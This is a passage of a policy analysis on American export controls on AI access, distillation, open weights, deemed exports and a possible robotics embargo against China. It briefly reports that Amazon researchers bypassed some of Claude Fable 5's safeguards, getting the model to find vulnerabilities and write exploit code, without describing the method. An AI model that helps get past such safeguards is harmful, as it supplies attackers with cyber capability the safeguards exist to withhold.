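Most people who use a closed model have no access to its weights. They type a question into a website, or their software sends one through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another), and the developer's servers send back an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in mainland China under their terms of service. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. These are commercial decisions that the companies can reverse. Until June 2026, the American government had never used export controls to decide who could use a running model.

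On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that wanted to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

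On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such letters impose a licence requirement on one named company without a public rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, in any country. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not lawful permanent residents. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

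Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, as it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. American customers, whom the order did not mention, also lost access.

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, which makes litigation software, sued the government on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on the same day, at the government's request,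 OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of government-approved customers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

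The government's stated purpose was to keep a dangerous cyber capability from anyone who might misuse it, not to slow China. A Canadian law firm lost access on the same terms as a company in Shanghai. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter. Even so, the case is the only test so far of an export control on access to a model, and an embargo on hosted AI would have to solve the same problems.

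### Whether access is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, under which BIS had drawn up its 2018 list of them. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for moving from a rule about particular countries to a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. BIS had used earlier is-informed letters mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers,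 according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

It is harder to say whether a foreigner who uses a model has received an export. Mayer Brown notes that BIS's old advice that remote use of software is not an export was still on its website in June, and that the pending Remote Access Security Act implies BIS lacked the power it was claiming.

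Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the order with the wording of the EAR. Giving a foreigner technology or source code within the United States is a deemed export only if it is a "release". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Users of Fable 5 see neither its weights nor its source code.

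The government can reply that access to a model is different because a customer who asks enough questions can train another model on the answers, so access slowly transfers technology. Harvard Law Review questions this argument. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model's abilities should make access to the model a release.

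Supporters of the order have a better argument about urgency. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always reached intangible technology, and that a government that fears a dangerous leak is right to stop the transfer first and examine the technical details later. This argument justifies a short suspension more easily than a lasting licence requirement. Legion's lawsuit could have settled whether the law allows either, but Lutnick withdrew the order that Legion wanted the court to strike down.

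Critics objected to how the government made the decision as much as to the decision itself. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through the interagency process for licence applications and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames the lack of a federal AI law, which leaves officials to use export controls for problems they were not written to address.

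The evidence of danger was also thin. Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said instead that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* counters that all software has flaws that need repair, and raises the question of whether any such claim now lets the government shut down an American model.

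### What a control by nationality requires

Few online services know their customers' citizenship. A billing address or an estimated location can't distinguish a Brazilian student in Boston from her American classmate. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of people who use their AI tools. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that would mean collecting identity documents on the scale of a national passport office. A provider ordered without notice to restrict access by nationality can comply only by switching the model off.

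An embargo on China could restrict companies rather than individuals. A provider could apply the headquarters test from BIS's chip rules to anyone who buys access in bulk, usually by checking business records. Individual Chinese citizens, including those living in the United States, could still use the models. This would only slightly weaken an embargo meant to slow AI developers, because a single person asking questions through a website learns little about how to build a model.

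The legal basis would still need work. One option, considered in the Harvard Law Review, is the Treasury's sanctions powers, which the government already uses to deny Russia certain cloud services. An order aimed at China would be closer to that precedent than the June order was. But the law behind those sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, if BIS also put the models on its control list.

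The remote-access rule of November 2026 already gives BIS some control over models hosted abroad, because computing power that a tenant uses to supply a model to a Chinese company counts towards the threshold. For models that run on servers in the United States, AI companies' own terms of service are still the main barrier to Chinese access.

BIS still has its most flexible tool, the is-informed letter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes BIS's growing use of these letters alongside informal talks with developers before they release a model. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they decline. Washington could quickly write a similar letter covering only Chinese customers. Its allies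 would have no say, and several were angry about the June order.

### Outputs and distillation

A model's answers may also count as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that this could include an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks. The provider would then have to screen each answer before sending it, much as its safety filters already do. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not use this approach in June, since his letter named the two models but no items that their answers might help make.

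Large numbers of ordinary answers matter more than individual dangerous ones for slowing Chinese AI, because developers can train competing models on them. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The new model does not copy the strong model's weights. It learns from examples of good work, such as a correct proof or a working program, which its developer would otherwise have to pay people to write or use computing power to produce by trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which American developers' terms of service generally forbid.

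Accusations that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American AI models multiplied in 2026. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this by systematically querying its models. *Agencies Warn Of Chinese AI Cos. Targeting US Models* (Weld, 2026) reported in September that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had made the same charge against Chinese companies in a joint document. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

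In the best-known accusation, American officials alleged immediately after Kimi K3's release that Moonshot had trained the model on the output of Fable 5. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release brought a year of unresolved policy arguments into a single news cycle. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model and credited its own innovations. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the allegation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 "had no impact as a distillation teacher".

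The dates support Lambert. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so the company had at most about 18 days of access. That is very little time to collect answers, train on them and test a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. The dates do not show whether Moonshot learned from earlier American models, which had been on sale for much longer. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of a model's skill came from distillation, because the developer's own research, data and computing power shaped the same weights.

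American companies have mostly responded to distillation by themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the major laboratories pledged early in 2026 to work together against it. They can look for usage that resembles data collection, close those accounts and warn one another. They can also hold a model back from general release, though this delays access for paying customers. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5 customers for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and it admits that this has lost it goodwill. Similar records would also help a company recognise distillation. None of these measures lets a provider control answers that customers have already received, and the House committee found that American firms are helping to supply the data on which Chinese models train.

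The government has few ways to add to this. A provider can sue for breach of its terms, but it may struggle to enforce an American judgment in China. BIS could put a developer on the Entity List, as it did with the Chinese developer Zhipu in January 2025. But Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still released a new open-weight model the day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5. In July 2026, S&P Global reported that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

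H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is a bill in Congress aimed at distillation. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging its passage on 15 November 2026, along with Entity List sanctions on the Chinese laboratories involved. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for detecting them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that its sponsors introduced it on 22 October and that it went to the House science committee.

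A multilateral ban on distillation would bind American developers too if it applied generally to learning from another company's model. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model. This was not a breach of secrecy, because Moonshot publishes its weights for anyone to use. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures if Washington uses distillation allegations to contain Chinese AI.

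### Published research and open weights

The EAR do not cover published research and software, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists make a similar exception for software and technology in the public domain. Researchers developed much of modern machine learning in open papers and shared code, which Chinese developers can download as easily as American ones, with no exporter to apply for a licence. The only way to keep such work from China is to stop researchers from publishing it, which would also keep it from everyone else.

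The United States tried something similar in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the government classified encryption as a munition because it feared adversaries would gain secure communications. American companies had to sell weakened versions of their software abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. In 1997 volunteers abroad rebuilt a newer version from printed books of its source code, because the regulations did not restrict books.

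US controls on encryption exports collapsed for several reasons. Academics in many countries published the underlying mathematics, programmers outside the United States wrote equivalent software, and American companies complained that they were losing sales for no benefit. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never settled the matter. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption made for export, and that attackers could exploit it.

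Like 1990s encryption software, open-weight models can be copied by anyone at almost no cost and can't be recalled. The EAR's exception for published material would probably cover them, and a developer ordered not to publish could make the same free-speech argument. A ban on American open-weight releases would also withhold little from China, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Chinese models account for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

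The encryption precedent fits closed models less well, because their developers keep the weights and much of the training method secret, while encryption researchers had already published the essentials. AI models also need far more computing power. A strong cipher takes a few pages of code and runs on any personal computer, but a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power to train and a good deal to run. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A restriction on chips therefore still limits what a country can do with a model it has downloaded, whereas no comparable control could have limited PGP.

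Restricting access to closed models withholds only the capabilities that free models lack. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills from July 2026. In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in a component of web browsers. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. In another test, a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.

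An embargo on closed models would therefore have withheld a real advantage in the summer of 2026, at least in this field. The advantage may not last long. K3 scored 32 per cent on the browser test, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is narrowing.

Delay is also a less demanding goal than that of the encryption controls. The American government wanted to keep strong encryption from its adversaries permanently, and it failed. If it had only wanted to delay the general use of strong encryption by some years, it could have claimed a partial success.

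### People and deemed exports

Some of the know-how for training a model well is in papers, and some comes from experience, such as knowing which data to leave out, why a training run fails after several weeks, and how to keep thousands of chips working on one problem. Engineers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs.

US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as a "deemed export" to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian, and one who holds a green card (permanent residence in the United States) does not count as foreign. The employer must work out what each person may see, apply for licences and keep unlicensed staff away from the controlled material.

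With ECCN 4E091 gone, no entry on the list routinely requires such a licence for general AI training methods or model weights. BIS could create one or send another letter. The effect could be wide, as the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. Rozenshtein warned that a control of this kind might lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault that worried the government, and Lutnick exempted the foreign employees two weeks later. He lifted the controls on 30 June, expressly including those on deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

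Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the effect on staff a decisive objection. They report that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would shut most engineers at American laboratories out of their laboratories' best models. This is an overstatement, because many foreign-born engineers are now American citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. An embargo on Chinese nationals alone would affect even fewer people, but American laboratories have already hired these people and need their skills, and some of them might take those skills to China.

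BIS can also restrict know-how by regulating what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 it required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and several Chinese companies lost American staff within days. A similar rule could stop Americans from helping Chinese companies train large models. It would have less effect than in chipmaking, where Chinese factories depended on American engineers to install and maintain American machines. Chinese AI laboratories rely mainly on Chinese researchers, and American law could not stop a Chinese citizen who has worked in California from going home to join one.

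Allies would find it hardest to agree on the part of an embargo that covers AI know-how. Japan and some European countries restrict the transfer of listed technology to foreigners, but a common rule on AI know-how would require them to define which parts of an engineer's knowledge are controlled. They would then have to ask universities and companies to check each employee's nationality. Each government could also attract researchers by applying the rule less strictly than its neighbours. China faces the same difficulty with its own catalogue, which restricts exports of some AI technology.

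## What a robotics embargo could and could not restrict

An embargo on rented computing power or closed models would withhold products in which American companies lead, but they do not lead in robotics. China makes nearly all of the world's humanoid robots, and its factories install more robot arms than factories in all other countries combined. The United States and its allies could still deny China some finished machines and a few precision parts, but this probably would not slow Chinese AI.

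### Factory arms and walking robots

An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm that welds, lifts or assembles in a factory. Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). Chinese suppliers provided 195,000 of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), so foreign suppliers provided about 159,000.

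Chinese robot brands' share of their home market rose from 30 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. It slipped to 55 per cent in 2025, when foreign brands' installations grew by 27 per cent and Chinese brands' by 15 per cent. Chinese brands held 85 per cent of the market in metal and machinery and 59 per cent in electronics, so foreign brands must hold a larger share in other industries, the largest of which is carmaking.

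The main foreign makers of large robot arms are FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, ABB of Switzerland and KUKA of Germany. TecnoAndroid's *Robot industriali, Trump li dichiara minaccia alla sicurezza USA* (2026) notes that no American company offers comparable heavy hardware. Washington therefore could not impose this embargo alone. Even with allied support, governments would need to stop the four companies from sending parts and designs to their own factories in China, where all of them build robots. KUKA would be even harder to restrict because the Chinese appliance maker Midea owns it.

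Walking robots are a much newer and smaller industry. Chinese companies accounted for 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). AP cites a Chinese government figure that puts their share of world sales of four-legged "robot dogs" at nearly 70 per cent. An embargo on selling finished humanoids to China would block only machines from non-Chinese makers, which together have 3 per cent of the market.

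American researchers depend on Chinese robots far more than Chinese researchers depend on American ones. KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts* describes an American trade association's review of 31 research papers led by American universities, all using humanoid or quadruped robots. In 28 of them, the researchers used robots from Unitree, a Hangzhou company. Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) lists Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia among the buyers of Unitree's robots.

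### The parts of a robot

Chinese robot makers depend on foreign suppliers mostly for parts. The table draws mainly on Cheung (2025), *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing*, which covers the components of a humanoid one by one. The testimony's market figures date mostly from 2022 to 2024, so Chinese suppliers have probably gained market share since.

| Part | Leading suppliers outside China | Position of Chinese suppliers |
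|---|---|---|
| AI processor | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei and others offer substitutes |
| Control software and simulators | American and European developers | Much of the foreign software is free to download |
| Joint motors | Maxon and Portescap (Switzerland), Faulhaber and TQ RoboDrive (Germany), Kollmorgen and Moog (United States) | Cheaper, but behind where precision matters most |
| Harmonic gears | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), with about 80 per cent of the world market | Suzhou Green Harmonic has about 26 per cent of the Chinese market |
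| Planetary roller screws | Rollvis and GSA (Switzerland), Ewellix (Sweden), Rexroth (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan) | Japanese and European makers had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market in 2022 |
| Six-axis force sensors | ATI (United States) | Kunwei and Sunrise Instruments sell sensors that are less sensitive and less robust |
| Batteries and magnets | Few at comparable scale | China is the main supplier |

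Developers train a robot's control model on data-centre chips, which American controls already cover, and a smaller chip on board the robot then runs the model. The controls exempt chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots, performs at most 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is at most 2,200. Nvidia announced a research partnership with Unitree in mid-2026, according to Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*.

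BIS could extend the controls to on-board chips, but China could replace these more easily than data-centre chips. Samsung makes the Orin's processor on an 8-nanometre production line, and China's leading chipmaker has been making 7-nanometre chips since about 2022. Huawei opened a centre in Shenzhen in November 2024 to work with robot makers on AI for their machines. Switching would take Chinese companies time, because they would have to rewrite software built around Nvidia's tools.

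An embargo could do even less about control software, because it could restrict only proprietary programs and the rest are already public. Many laboratories use the Robot Operating System, a free set of programs through which a robot's sensors, motors and planning software exchange data. Google DeepMind gives away MuJoCo, a simulator in which a virtual robot can practise walking thousands of times without damaging a real robot.

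Motors turn too fast and too weakly to move a limb directly, so nearly every joint needs a gear. In a harmonic gear, an oval plug spins inside a thin steel cup and bends it, pressing the cup's outer teeth into those of a rigid ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, the cup shifts by two teeth for each turn of the plug. A hundred turns of the motor therefore turn the limb once, with very little play. The hard part is making a cup that can bend millions of times without cracking. Cheung judges that Chinese gears are still less precise and durable than Japanese ones but that the gap has narrowed.

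A robot's thighs and upper arms often use a planetary roller screw, which turns rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers around a central screw share the load, so the part can take heavy shocks. Making one requires dozens of turning, heating and grinding steps, skilled workers, and precise machines that have mostly come from abroad.

*Embodied AI*, Sobolik's Hudson Institute report on how the United States can beat China in robotics, lists ball screws, the more common type of screw, among the parts in which the West leads. Its evidence concerns the high-end market, where Chinese manufacturers still relied on Japanese and European screws and grinding machines. But Sun reported in the South China Morning Post that Tesla and Figure, two American humanoid makers, buy many core components from China, including ball screws. Both reports can be right, because a company trying to build a cheap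 humanoid may accept a less precise screw.

Force sensors measure pushes and twists in every direction, so that a robot's hand can hold an egg without crushing it. Cheung cites an estimate that they make up as much as 15 per cent of a humanoid's component costs. China is the main source of most other parts. It supplies most of the batteries, motor controllers and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) in robots, according to the research firm Gavekal Technologies, cited by KrASIA. China also dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets for robots' motors, which gives Beijing a way to retaliate.

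Actuators, the units that drive a robot's joints, make up 40 to 60 per cent of a humanoid's hardware cost, according to Gavekal. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026), relaying figures that Ars Technica attributed to Morgan Stanley, reports that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and about $58,000 on average from elsewhere. At those prices, companies outside China would pay about 2.6 times as much for actuators if the two supply chains separated. China may still depend on foreign parts, since a Chinese actuator may contain a Japanese gear.

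### The case for controlling gears, screws and sensors

Supporters of a robotics embargo mostly accept that China leads in finished walking robots. Sobolik proposes controlling exports of "vital components like ball screws and sensors" and persuading Japan and Germany to do the same. Cheung recommends targeted controls on AI chips, actuators and navigation sensors, and cooperation with Japan, Germany and South Korea.

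Their argument resembles the one for controlling exports of chipmaking machines. A handful of companies in a few friendly countries make the best screws, and Chinese industry analysts describe the dependence as acute. An agreement among those countries could cover nearly all of the high-end supply. Sobolik adds that Washington recognised the danger from Huawei's telephone networks only after the company dominated the market, whereas robotics is still young. Chinese manufacturers such as Hengli are already investing in screws, so the opportunity will shrink every year.

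Roller screws would be harder to embargo than the lithography machines used to make chips. Lithography machines are too big to smuggle and only a few customers can use them, while a roller screw fits in a suitcase and has many ordinary uses in machine tools, aircraft and cars. A German exporter could not easily tell whether a Chinese distributor would sell its screws to a humanoid maker or a packaging plant. A robot with an inferior screw also still works, although it may wear out sooner or move less smoothly, whereas a chip factory without the right lithography machine cannot make the finest chips economically.

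The machines that grind the screws would be a better target, since they are large, expensive and few, and they need servicing. Governments have long treated precise machine tools as sensitive, especially since a Japanese company secretly sold some to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The Wassenaar list already covers the most accurate ones, including grinding machines. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen trade bulletin, reported in August that new Japanese export rules on machine tools had taken effect. A control on grinders would slow China's efforts to replace foreign screws, but companies could keep using the grinders they already have.

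### Existing controls on robots

The robot entry in the Wassenaar list's second category, materials processing, covers three kinds of robots: those built to meet safety standards for places with explosive munitions, those hardened against heavy radiation, and those designed to work above 30,000 metres. An earlier version also covered robots that could process full three-dimensional images in real time, but the members dropped that provision. Ordinary factory arms with cameras and AI software therefore need no licence under this entry, and neither do humanoids. A multilateral embargo on advanced robots would require the members to agree to control a class of machine that they have mostly left uncontrolled.

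The American measures of 2026 restrict imports into the United States but do not stop China from buying robots. On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices for sale, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. CAICT's *FCC issues ban on foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters* (2026) describes these as mobile machines, including humanoids and quadrupeds, that can find their way over land. The FCC left out fixed industrial arms but included robot vacuum cleaners.

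A device on the Covered List cannot get the approval it needs for sale in the United States. The restriction applies only to new models, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, so shops may keep importing models the FCC has already approved. It covers devices produced in any foreign country, including allies. Thompson Hine (2026), a law firm, notes that "foreign-produced" means anything that fails the government's Buy American test, which considers the place of manufacture and the share of domestic parts. To pass, a robot assembled in Texas will need more than 65 per cent domestic components by value in 2028 and more than 75 per cent in 2029. The Department of War can exempt individual devices.

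The FCC relied on a finding by security officials that foreign companies or governments could use networked robots to watch Americans or take control of the machines. Its restriction could affect Chinese robot makers only by reducing their sales. PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* quotes Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li, who thinks the restriction "will not materially slow China's overall humanoid development" because China has a large manufacturing base and other export markets. Humanoid.guide reports that many Chinese makers are looking mainly to Europe. Lost American sales will still hurt some of them, since AP reports that overseas revenue makes up more than 40 per cent of Unitree's total.

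On 28 October 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation on industrial robots and machinery under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation imposes no tariffs or quotas yet, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Trump ordered officials to negotiate with trading partners and report within 180 days, by about 26 April 2027, after which he may impose either. The Commerce Department found that the United States imports most types of robots and industrial machinery, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026).

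To join an embargo, Japan, Germany and Switzerland would have to give up a Chinese market that bought about 159,000 foreign-brand robots in 2025. Washington is also threatening to tax foreign robots, which would make it harder for these allies to sell more in the United States, where factories installed nearly 38,500 robots of all brands that year.

### China's export licences

On 30 November 2026, China announced its own export controls on robots, which take effect on 29 December. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制* (2026) reproduces the notice, Announcement No. 63 of the commerce ministry and the customs administration. Exporters will need a licence for a legged robot that meets any one of the thresholds below. A wheel-legged robot has wheels on its legs.

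| Property | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Temperatures at which it works reliably | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Radio set or satellite link |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
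| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest obstacle it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

News reports differ on whether the controls cover humanoids. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, described curbs on some of China's most advanced humanoids, while AP found that finished two-legged humanoids appeared to be broadly exempt. The ministry's notice supports AP with respect to the machines themselves. It excludes robots with one or two legs, whatever their weight or speed, unless users can join them into a robot that meets the thresholds. Modern Robotics & A.I. explains that Unitree's small R1 humanoid is exempt because it weighs less than 30 kilograms, but under the notice's wording a 100-kilogram two-legged robot would be exempt too.

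The entries for software and technology are much broader. They apply to "all types" of legged robots, which the ministry defines as robots that move on one or more legs, so they cover humanoids. The software entry covers robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to cloud servers, and systems for collecting data and training models, if they are specially designed for legged robots. The technology entry lists ten fields, including dexterous hands, robotic arms, flexible joints, navigation and swarm coordination. Motion-control technology for basic research is exempt.

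The notice also covers integrated joints, which combine a motor, a gear, a position sensor and the electronics that drive them. An exporter needs a licence only if the joint meets three conditions. Its maximum torque must exceed 200 newton-metres, roughly the turning force of a 20-kilogram weight hanging from the end of a one-metre bar. It must also produce more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight, and its maker must have designed it specially for a robot that itself needs a licence.

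Foreign companies such as Tesla, which uses many Chinese components in its Optimus humanoid, may be less exposed than some reports suggest. A joint specially designed for a two-legged humanoid appears to fall outside the hardware entry, even if it is very powerful. But a Chinese supplier could need a licence to send Tesla the joint's design, because the technology entry includes humanoids. Developing parts with Chinese suppliers would therefore become harder than buying finished ones.

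China justifies its controls on similar grounds to the United States. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AP that Beijing seemed to be balancing ordinary sales against control of its high-performance robots, core components and software. China could tighten the controls by refusing licences or lowering the thresholds, and allied governments that cut off gears and screws would have to expect it to consider doing so.

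### Whether denying robots would slow Chinese AI

Robots could contribute to AI by supplying training data. In a common method, a person steers a robot through a task such as folding a shirt while the robot records its camera images, joint positions and movements. Developers then train a model to produce similar movements in similar scenes. They have far less of this data than text, because people have been writing books and web pages for decades without recording robots' movements.

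According to Counterpoint research cited in OODA Loop's *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*, about 16,000 humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025, mainly for data collection and research, and more than four in five were in China. Chinese developers may therefore have an advantage in data collected by humanoid robots. An embargo could reduce that advantage only by denying China parts, which would make Chinese robots scarcer or worse.

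Robot data are also useful mostly for robotics. Developers train language models on text, images and computer-generated data, and humanoid robots have contributed little to China's best-known models. Some researchers expect that AI will eventually need experience of the physical world to become generally intelligent, which would make robot data much more important. There is still little evidence for this, and *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's CSET, stresses how new the convergence of AI and robotics is.

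Robotics depends on chips more than AI depends on robots. Developers need data-centre chips to train control models and run large numbers of simulated robots at once, and Cheung describes American chip controls as a significant obstacle to China's humanoid industry. A government could therefore slow Chinese robotics more by restricting compute than by restricting gears.

Factory automation is less closely linked to AI development, though an embargo would have more to withhold. If every foreign brand stopped supplying industrial robots, China would lose 45 per cent of its annual installations. Chinese brands would need a little over four years to fill the gap if they kept growing at 15 per cent a year and demand stayed the same. Rising demand would lengthen that time, but gaining their foreign rivals' customers and revenue would shorten it. The loss would raise costs for makers of cars, phones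 and machinery, but few of them determine how fast AI models improve.

A robotics embargo could slow Chinese AI mainly through chip factories, where robots move silicon wafers between the machines that process them. A shortage of these robots could limit the supply of Chinese AI chips. The Wassenaar list already covers some automated wafer-handling systems as chipmaking equipment, and governments could extend those controls without restricting welding robots for car plants.

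The strongest argument for an embargo is military use. Sobolik describes a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back at a joint exercise between China and Cambodia in 2024. Chinese military researchers see humanoids as suited to fighting in cities, where they could use stairs and doors built for people, attack in large numbers and draw fire away from soldiers. Sobolik cites a Chinese analyst who calls the risk of casualties in street fighting the biggest obstacle to taking Taiwan. Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* reports that China's defence industry has been speeding up research on military humanoids.

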